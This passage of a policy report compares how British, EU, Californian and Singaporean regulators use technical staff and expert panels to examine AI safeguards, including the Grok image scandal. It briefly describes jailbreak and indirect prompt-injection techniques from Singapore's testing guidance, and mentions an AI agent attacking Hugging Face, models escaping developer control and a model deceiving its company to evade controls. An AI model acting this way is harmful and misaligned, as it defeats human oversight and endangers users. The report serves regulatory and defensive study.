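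Regulators with their own laboratories also use outside evidence. The European Commission reported that its May 2026 decision against the shopping platform Temu relied partly on a mystery shopping exercise that an independent testing organization carried out for it. The Commission's provisional finding in February that TikTok's design was addictive drew on TikTok's internal data and documents, the company's answers to formal questions, published research and interviews with experts, according to IT-Online. In November the Commission provisionally found a related breach in TikTok's "For You" feed, which can show a user more and more videos about sadness or body image, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

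The TikTok cases suggest that technical staff can be as useful for reading a company's data as for testing its product. An outside researcher can watch what a feed recommends to a test account. A regulator whose staff know which records to request can also ask how long millions of real users stayed and what the company's engineers wrote about it.

### A safeguard failure that needed no jailbreak

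Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and his social network X includes a version of it. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it in plain words to undress them. Some of the photos were of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

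Most of the failures AISI and CAISI have found involved someone bypassing a safeguard. Grok's users mostly just asked for what they wanted, so the main question for a regulator was whether the company had put adequate safeguards in place at all. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. In Vergnolle's view, the company chose to leave out protections for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

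Showing that the safeguards were weak took no special expertise, but testing them raised a legal problem. Under British law, possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime even if a computer made it. Since February 6, 2026, it has also been illegal to create or request an intimate image of an adult without that person's consent. A researcher who repeated the worst requests could commit the offense under investigation. Testers can use photos of consenting adults instead, but that leaves the protection of children largely untested.

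### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation a week later. On January 15, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Several other governments were also pressing X, so Ofcom probably deserves only part of the credit. Still, the act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, which gave X a strong reason to respond.

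Ofcom could investigate only part of the problem because the Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that the act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot produce pornography. If the Grok account posted an illegal image on X, Ofcom could investigate whether X had done enough to prevent it, but it could not investigate the creation of the same image if someone made it privately in the standalone Grok app.

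That left Ofcom with only a narrow possible case against xAI, over whether the standalone app had proper age checks for pornography. In February it was still considering whether to open one. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened a broader investigation of both X and xAI on the same day, covering how the companies developed Grok as well as how they deployed it. It is asking, among other things, whether they built in appropriate safeguards against harmful images made with people's personal data.

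Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened the case, and sent more later. A company can face a fine for late, incomplete or inaccurate answers. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, the evidence showed that under certain conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography behind X's age gates. Ofcom told X, which immediately changed its systems.

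This quickly fixed a real fault, but the fault was not directly connected with the Grok images. After the fix, Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without ruling on them, and concentrated on whether X had protected people from illegal content. It had not yet issued even a provisional decision, and promised another update before the end of the year.

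Ofcom has not said whether its staff found the age-gate flaw by trying out accounts or by reading X's records. It has people who could do either. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technology experts, including about 60 AI specialists. The Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom require a company to run a test while officials watch remotely. In its updates about X, Ofcom mentions requests for information but no test of Grok.

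The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in October that the chatbot Grok still made sexualized images when asked, even when users said the people in them had not consented. The article does not attribute this finding to Ofcom. It probably refers to tests that Reuters reporters ran in February, in which case Grok may have changed since.

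In May, Ofcom (2026) described reviewing evidence from at least eight outside groups, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that illegal hate and terrorist content persisted on large social media sites. X agreed with Ofcom on targets for reviewing reports of such content faster. X had met the targets by October, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X removed the material. The targets were easy to check because they measured speed, but they did not measure whether X was making the right decisions.

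### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26, two weeks after Ofcom. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out the duties at issue. X had to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It also had to send the Commission a special risk assessment before launching any Grok feature with a critical impact on those risks.

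The special assessment is the closest the DSA comes to pre-deployment testing. However, the company carries it out, and the Commission can read the result only if the company decides that a new feature is important enough to need an assessment.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. The reports discussed protecting minors mainly in terms of age checks and access to the platform. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on X as low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system, and wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave out such services at will.

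Anyone at the Commission who read those reports could have seen the omission before the scandal, without testing a model, if they knew that a chatbot that edits photos creates different risks from a social media feed. Reviewing such reports is a good use of technical staff and takes far fewer resources than red-teaming.

The Commission's short announcement of the case does not mention ECAT or any test of Grok, so it is not publicly known whether ECAT's staff worked on it. On December 3, Vergnolle still described the case as undecided.

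| | European Commission | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 26, 2026 | January 12, 2026 |
| Main question | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content |
| Technical evidence made public | None from the Commission; X's own risk reports omit Grok | A flaw in X's age checks, not directly related to the Grok images |
| Part played by the regulator's technical staff | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
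| Decision on the Grok images | None as of December 3 | None as of October 14 |

### New rules before a verdict

Lawmakers moved faster than either investigation. Creating or requesting intimate images without consent became a criminal offense in Britain in February 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photos, took effect at the start of December.

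Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before enforcing the ones it already had. If the Commission cannot act on images of child abuse, which almost everyone agrees are illegal, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. Vergnolle adds that the American administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the DSA less strictly, and a fine for X would test whether they can resist that pressure.

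The DSA's duties on systemic risk apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so they would never cover a small app that only undresses people in photos. A ban on the tool itself can reach that app, which answers part of this objection. For a service as large as X, though, the DSA already required a risk assessment and protective measures, and a second prohibition will not help much unless someone checks whether the chatbot still undresses people on request.

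### Legal powers without early access

These regulators can demand information that CAISI and AISI must negotiate for. The DSA lets the Commission order a large platform to explain its algorithms and give access to them, and Ofcom can fine a company that answers its questions inadequately. A company cannot end an inquiry by refusing to cooperate. Its lawyers can dispute the findings, but the regulator eventually has to decide whether the company broke the law and explain its decision.

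The same legal process makes regulators slow. The Commission took about 19 months to reach its Temu decision and two years to fine X over its checkmarks and ad library. Companies need time to answer accusations, and a decision that ignored their rights would probably fail in court. But a model can change many times in two years, and by the time a case reaches a judge, nobody may be able to repeat the original test. Technical staff therefore need to make dated records of the prompts, answers and model version early.

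These regulators also usually act after harm has occurred. Ofcom first contacted X about Grok when the images were already circulating. AISI might have found the weakness before launch if xAI had let it test Grok's image features.

Grok was also an easy case technically. These regulators' staff mostly know about recommendation systems, advertising, prices and personal data, and they could judge a digitally undressed photo without help. They would find it much harder to judge whether a jailbroken model's advice on growing a virus was accurate enough to be dangerous. That takes biologists as well as people who can attack a classifier, and few regulators would have enough such cases to keep them busy.

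Britain could avoid building that expertise twice by lending AISI's testers to Ofcom for particular cases. The Commission did something similar when it hired an outside organization to test products from Temu. The testers would have to keep records that could withstand a challenge in court, and Ofcom would have to explain which legal duty the test was meant to examine. Under present law, the arrangement would not cover the creation of images in a private conversation with the standalone Grok app.

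## Expert advisory panels in the EU and California

A regulator that only occasionally needs a biologist, or someone who can attack a classifier, can borrow one from a university. In June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 outside experts to advise it and national authorities on enforcing the AI Act. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested a single report in 2024 after vetoing an AI safety bill. The state turned much of that report into law 104 days after its publication. The EU panel has a standing role and formal powers, but by late November the Commission had not announced any alert or opinion from it.

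### Choosing 60 independent experts

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a scientific panel. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. One area includes red-teaming and another includes filters and other safeguards, so the Commission was looking for people who could judge a jailbreak result. At least four-fifths of the members had to come from the EU or associated countries such as Norway, with no more than three from any one country. The Commission's list of 60 members includes 11 from other countries, one below the limit. One of the 11 is Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also helped write the EU's code of practice.

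Members may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models when they apply or during their term. Someone who left an AI company a month before applying could still join. The rule is less clear about an expert whose employer tests models for a developer, because the employer holds the contract. Members must also declare their investments, and their jobs, consulting and research funding from the past five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

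Members serve renewable two-year terms without a salary. The Commission reimburses their travel but pays them only for leading or contributing to tasks that the AI Office has requested. They may therefore receive no pay for gathering evidence for an unsolicited warning.

The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat assigns members to tasks after consulting the chair, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt rules of procedure or hold hearings. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The panel is therefore more clearly independent of AI companies than of the regulator it advises.

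### What a formal alert can do

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if a model appears to meet the act's conditions for systemic risk. The act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations. A simple majority must approve the alert, which is 31 votes if all 60 members vote.

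An alert allows the AI Office to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. The Commission can also designate the model as having systemic risk, which makes the Article 55 duties apply. But the alert does not oblige the office to use these powers, and the office can send requests to companies without one, as it has done since August.

An alert would matter most for a model that the office had overlooked or was reluctant to pursue, because officials would find it awkward to ignore most of their own experts. They would feel less pressure if nobody outside knew about the alert. The Commission has promised to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but its list of documents to publish does not include alerts.

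With the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, a member can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer, such as whether it has fixed a universal jailbreak the member has read about. The office can refuse. It can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would give them the access they otherwise lack.

### A separate forum for interested parties

The Commission appointed an Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel, with members from companies, civil society and academia. According to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the forum covers the whole act, including technical standards, while the panel concentrates on general-purpose models. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats on the forum.

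The forum elected two leaders on November 16, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the AI analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial views, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents the other members. An AI company's employee can therefore help lead the forum but cannot sit on the scientific panel. This division is sensible because companies know what a rule would cost them but should not judge whether their own safeguards work.

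### The panel's first six months

On October 9 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen. They discussed models that had escaped their developers' control, whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself. The same day, Virkkunen described the EU's existing rules as adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The panel can help explain how a model escaped from a test, but lawyers would need to judge whether the AI Act's research exemption covers that test.

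After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. One subject of those requests, the monitoring of new models, had been on the October agenda, but the Commission has not said which questions came from the panel.

The panel first met in person on November 23, when members were still working out what to do on evaluations, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Earlier in 2026, an analyst cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* had recommended strengthening the panel to help combine British-style technical expertise with the EU's legal powers. The panel's 60 part-time advisers can help with that, but they cannot replace full-time testers like those at AISI.

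### California's report after the veto

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to recommend a better approach. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sets out eight principles and takes no position on any particular bill.

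Two of the working group's points concern jailbreaks directly. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so an outsider who finds a flaw risks losing access or being sued. The group wanted a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for testers who act in the public interest. It also pointed out that attackers can reuse a jailbreak on other companies' models, and recommended a system for passing reports to everyone who may need to act.

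A suitable bill, SB 53, was already going through the legislature. It was written by Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* shows that the bill was introduced in January 2025 and passed the Senate by May 28, under a caption about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments on September 5 added the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which contains the main duties for developers. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

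| Working group's recommendation | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices and how developers protect model weights | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Adopted |
| Disclose tests before release, including how rigorous and independent they were | Large developers must summarize their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved | Partly adopted |
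| Disclose how people use models | Developers must state only the intended uses | Mostly dropped |
| Protect outside testers | Nothing | Dropped |
| Send reports of flaws to everyone who may need to act | Officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government | Changed |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protects employees responsible for serious safety risks | Narrowed |
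| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Adopted |
| Avoid relying on computing power alone or on general measures of company size | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Changed |
| Keep thresholds up to date | Requires an annual review, first due by January 2027 | Adopted |

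The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are good evidence of the working group's influence. They credit the group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature's findings copy the sentence but leave out third-party evaluations without explanation.

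In the annual review of thresholds, officials must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies to it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had highlighted the same three considerations.

### What SB 53 requires on safeguards

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it reduces catastrophic risks, checks that its safeguards are adequate and uses outsiders to test them. The law does not set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks or require an outside test. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Officials can check whether a company kept its promises, but a company can limit what it has to comply with by promising little.

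The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply to a company that praised its safeguards while hiding a serious jailbreak. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the AI Act's limit.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that gave expert-level help with a biological weapon could qualify. A jailbreak that helped a human hacker probably would not, because the cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the jailbreak that Amazon reported in Claude Fable 5 would probably fall outside the law.

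Developers must report most incidents only after serious harm has occurred, so they need not report a universal jailbreak that a tester finds before it causes such harm. OpenAI might not even have had to report the attack on Hugging Face by an agent running on its models, since the attack apparently injured nobody. It would have had to report the attack if a model had deceived the company to get around its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

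Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow definition of incidents and widening it as officials learned from the reports. SB 53's annual review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not which incidents developers must report.

### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026). In a second complaint in September, the group said OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

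Both complaints show a benefit of requiring companies to publish their plans. A small nonprofit with no access to the models could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it released, though it could not test whether the safeguards worked.

The Hugging Face attack led to stronger action. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August, and OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*).

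California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance claims long predate SB 53, and deceiving the public was already illegal, so the case may reveal little about how well the new law works.

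California Attorney General Rob Bonta will need technical staff to prove what OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring could have prevented. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The state's first summary of incident reports is due in 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many developers have filed them.

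### Why California acted so quickly

Timing helped, because Newsom had rejected one bill and publicly asked for advice on what to do instead. He would have found it hard to reject a second bill based on that advice. Wiener's bill had already passed one chamber when the final report came out, so lawmakers could add to it instead of starting again. The group's question was also fairly narrow, and much of its advice was to make companies publish what they already recorded. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

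SB 53 had influences besides the working group. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and SB 1047 had already included measures to increase openness about safety practices. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes SB 53 as drafted in line with the governor's report, but Wiener might have proposed similar duties without it. The group probably contributed some of the wording and made the bill easier for Newsom to sign.

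The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal panel, also recommended a system for reporting harm from AI, and some of the people who wrote that recommendation later helped write the California report. Congress has passed no law creating such a system for frontier models, while California did so within months of the working group's report. California, though, had a governor who had asked for advice and a bill ready to include it.

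### Objections to advisory panels

Critics object that part-time members cannot keep up with AI. This mattered little in California, where academics had about nine months to write one report on questions that did not change from week to week. It is a bigger problem for the EU panel, which held only two regular meetings and one special one in its first six months, while AISI has found universal jailbreaks within hours. Small groups of paid members could work faster, but only if the AI Office requests the work.

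Another common objection is lack of access to models. Bommasani and colleagues showed, without breaking into a model, that companies disclosed too little about their safeguards. The EU panel, however, advises on particular models, so it will eventually need test results that only the companies or the AI Office can provide.

The EU has stricter published rules on industry ties than California. California's authors came from universities and the Carnegie Endowment, but academics can also have consulting work or investments, which the EU's declarations are meant to reveal. Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage reviewed the California draft and now sit on the EU panel. Few people have this expertise, and choosing the same ones repeatedly gives a small group influence over the rules in several places.

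Governments can also ignore the parts of a panel's advice they dislike. California adopted the working group's ideas about disclosure but not its proposed protection for outside testers, who might have shown whether the disclosures were true. The state later created a designation for evaluators, but this only partly makes up for the omission because using designated evaluators is optional.

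## Singapore's testing tools and voluntary guidance

Singapore also leaves outside testing of AI optional, but its government gives companies free testing software, introduces them to testing firms and writes guidance based on what they learn. As of early December 2026, most companies could ignore that guidance without breaking any rule. Banks and insurers have less freedom, because their regulator has told them what it will expect from October 2027.

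### Who employs the engineers

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, writes most of the guidance. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the agency as an economic developer, a regulator and a promoter of digital inclusion. CAISI and the EU AI Office combine similar roles. IMDA also owns the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the testing software and works with companies.

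Other engineers work at the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) and the Cyber Security Agency. Both have developed and run AI tests for government agencies and industry, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has an office for financial infrastructure and AI. The head of that office received industry comments on draft AI guidelines, including a letter from ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms.

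In the government's main testing program, however, the people who attacked the AI systems worked for private firms such as PwC, Resaro and Advai. IMDA's staff mostly studied the firms' testing and wrote guidance based on what they learned.

IMDA concentrates on applications, the products that companies build on someone else's model. A hospital that uses a language model to summarize medical reports has to connect it to patient records and add its own instructions and filters. Any of these additions can fail even if the model is sound. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper for a machine learning workshop in Vancouver, also attributes distinct safety risks to the components developers add.

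### From a testing tool to a pilot

Project Moonshot is the foundation's open-source toolkit for testing these applications. A tester connects it to an application, picks a set of tests and chooses how many prompts to send. In some tests, another AI model judges the answers. Moonshot then gives a grade from A to E, as AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains. A company can therefore run basic tests without hiring a red team.

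The tests that Moonshot offered with IMDA's draft guidance in 2025 included 17,487 general-knowledge questions and 198,884 prompts about toxic language, but only 251 prompts that tested resistance to deliberate attack. Those 251 came from a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions meant to override the developer's. Even if they were a random sample of possible attacks and an application withstood them all, it could still fail on up to 1.2% of similar attacks, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers would also write new ones.

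In February 2025, IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how companies test applications in practice. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 16 specialist firms tested applications from 17 organizations. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions. The applications included Changi Airport's virtual assistant, a hospital's tool for summarizing reports and a service that checks messages for scams. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to be independent of the organization that built or deployed it.

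Each organization chose which risks to test. The report, released on May 29, 2025, lists inaccuracy as a risk for 15 applications, unsafe content for nine and security for three. Testers red-teamed seven of the applications. One firm tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal trade secrets, and another examined how the airport's assistant responded in six areas of unsafe content. Ready-made benchmarks rarely fit the applications, so testers relied more on data written or generated for each case. The foundation advised later testers to examine an application's internal steps as well as its final answers, and to have people check the AI models that grade those answers.

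IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results. This probably made companies more willing to join, since a government agency would not learn how badly their products had done. But it also meant the government could not calculate a failure rate from the pilot. Unlike AISI, which carries out its own attacks, IMDA learned mainly how other people design such tests.

### How the starter kit changed

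IMDA released a draft starter kit for testing applications alongside the pilot's results. It invited comments until June 25, 2025, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the draft covered: hallucination (made-up or false answers), undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to adversarial attack.

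More than 60 companies sent feedback, and IMDA consulted experts from GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency. In January, IMDA published version 1.0 as the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It added a fifth risk, bias in decision-making, which the pilot's report had listed for five applications.

Version 1.0 covers far more kinds of attack than the single test in Moonshot. IMDA describes ten groups of techniques, including disguised text, role-play, gradual pressure over several messages, and switching to a language that the filters handle badly. It recommends combining these techniques with goals that suit the application, such as extracting customer records, and varying their difficulty. It also recommends red-teaming in which the attacker adapts to the application's answers.

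The kit also covers indirect attacks. A tester hides instructions in a document or web page that the application will read, then makes an ordinary request and checks whether the application follows the hidden instructions. This matters for a company whose chatbot searches the web or reads customers' emails, because an attack can come from that content even when the person typing the request means no harm.

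When an attack succeeds, IMDA wants engineers to find out which component failed. If a filter scores each request, they should check whether it missed the attack entirely or scored it just below the blocking threshold. They can then add another filter, or lower the threshold and accept that the application will block more legitimate requests. If they change the application's standing instructions, they should rerun all the tests, because fixing one failure can cause another. A law could require much the same process, but the kit sets no deadline for repairs and doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them.

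Part of this advice comes from the pilot. Fourtitude, which supplies customer service chatbots in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, wrote 68 questions on subjects such as race, religion and safety. The testing firm AIDX used AI models to turn them into 680 adversarial prompts and applied ten attack techniques. IMDA presents this in the kit as an example for other companies. It is therefore easier to trace how a test led to published guidance here than in most cases of technical advice. However, the kit describes only the method and does not give the share of attacks that worked.

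The ready-made attack tests were still weak in January 2026. IMDA listed four as reference points, but one was still in development and another was available only on request. The only one in Moonshot was a newer version of the test behind the 251 prompts. IMDA warned that companies could not use it unchanged on a complete application, because it works by altering the application's standing instructions. A company that wanted a serious test of jailbreak resistance still had to build one or pay a specialist.

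IMDA also lets each company set its own pass mark, on the reasonable grounds that a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general helpdesk. But a company could then reach "baseline safety and reliability" by choosing a lenient pass mark. The EU's code of practice has the same weakness, but the AI Office can challenge a company's choice, whereas IMDA has no such role under the kit.

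The foundation followed the pilot with a sandbox, a continuing program that pairs companies with testers. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview* (2025) asks applicants to contribute something new, such as a test of an AI agent or a test in an industry that the pilot missed. Selecting for novelty is a good way to improve the guidance, but it will not show how safe ordinary chatbots are, because companies with familiar products are less likely to qualify.

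### Red-teaming in Asian languages

Many AI safety tests are in English, although much of Asia uses the same models in other languages. In November and December 2024, IMDA ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI. More than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which comes from Singapore's national AI program.

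GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that more than 50 of the participants met in person for the exercise in November, while others took part online. They looked for cultural bias in everyday use, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, so the challenge measured something different from AISI's jailbreak tests. The participants knew the local language and culture and could recognize an insult that an American laboratory would probably miss.

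IMDA published its method in February 2025 so that other countries could run comparable tests. The paper *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) proposes a model for public red-teaming and draws lessons from the challenge and two exercises in the United States.

The 2026 challenge moved from testing models for stereotypes to testing applications for data leaks, one of the risks in the starter kit. It attracted more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). One of the challenge's main findings was that an application's helpfulness often makes it less secure. IMDA staff told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that safeguards that look strong in English "can quietly fail" when users switch to another language, script or regional slang.

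It is less clear how much the challenges changed the guidance. Version 1.0 of the starter kit lists switching languages as an attack technique. But in the opening pages IMDA credits the pilot, the consultation, workshops, government experts and published research, and does not mention the 2024 challenge. In January 2026, IMDA was still developing tests of undesirable content for Singapore and its neighbors, while Moonshot already had one for Western countries. For Singapore, IMDA suggested two substitutes in the meantime, including RabakBench, which GovTech publishes.

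The Singapore AI Safety Institute presented the 2024 challenge as support for joint testing by the international network of national institutes. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sent observers to the 2026 challenge. National institutes also run tests together. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, for example, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. A joint exercise can combine the British and American institutes' experience in attacking models with Singapore's access to speakers of Asian languages.

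### Guidance on agents and chatbots

At the World Economic Forum on January 22, 2026, IMDA launched a framework for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. K&L Gates' *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* calls it the world's first comprehensive framework of its kind. The framework makes people ultimately accountable for what agents do. Under the framework, organizations should tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, they should also train staff to keep the basic skills they need when an agent does part of their work.

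In May, IMDA added examples of how organizations had applied the framework, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. That month it also published a discussion paper on who should be legally responsible for agents. On July 20 it issued guidelines asking companies to publish an information card for each chatbot they offer the public. Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* compares the card to a medicine label. The card should explain what the chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, how the company uses people's data and how to report a problem.

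Under each heading, the company should make at least one specific statement that users can act on. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, and it does not have to vouch for safety tests that the model's developer ran internally. The company could therefore state on the card that a chatbot filters sexual content without telling parents how easily a teenager could get past the filter.

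| Document | Date | For whom | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter kit | Draft May 2025; version 1.0 January 2026 | Companies that build or test applications | Voluntary |
| Framework for AI agents | January 22, 2026; updated May 2026 | Organizations that use agents | Guidance |
| Discussion paper on responsibility for agents | May 2026 | Anyone interested in the law | None |
| Chatbot transparency guidelines | July 20, 2026 | Companies with public chatbots | Voluntary; sector regulators may refer to them |
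| MAS guidelines on AI risk | October 7, 2026 | All financial institutions | Supervisory expectations from October 2027 |

### What MAS expects of banks

MAS consulted on its guidelines from November 13, 2025, to January 31, 2026, and issued the final version on October 7. They cover every financial institution and every kind of AI. Under the guidelines, boards and senior managers should oversee the risks, with clear responsibility for each. Firms should manage AI risks from development through use, including those of AI they buy from others, and may scale their effort to the severity of the risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

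Under the guidelines, firms should have their oversight and risk management systems ready by October 7, 2027, and the more detailed controls and skills a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what extra guidance firms need for AI agents, Tan (2026) writes in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*.

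Like IMDA, MAS developed practical advice with industry. In March 2026 it published a risk management toolkit by a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other organizations. Four days later, the Association of Banks in Singapore released a handbook on safeguards for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. By July, MAS was also working with financial firms on safeguards for AI agents, as Lim (2026) reported in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*. That month MAS formed a task force with the bank association on the cyber risks of frontier models.

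The guidelines are not binding. MAS creates legal duties through other instruments, such as directives and notices (AML-CFT, *Regulatory Instruments Issued by MAS*). But a bank has more reason to follow MAS guidelines than a software company has to follow the starter kit. In earlier guidelines on technology risk, MAS (2021) stated that when it supervises a firm, it considers how well the firm observes the spirit of those guidelines. If MAS treats the AI guidelines the same way, a bank that ignores them can expect difficult questions from MAS.

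MAS also said that the 2021 guidelines did not define the standard of care that firms owe their customers. If MAS took a similar approach to AI, the new guidelines would be less useful to a customer suing a bank over money lost because somebody jailbroke its chatbot. Lawyers at Conventus Law still expected the draft to require major compliance work, although they found it generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act.

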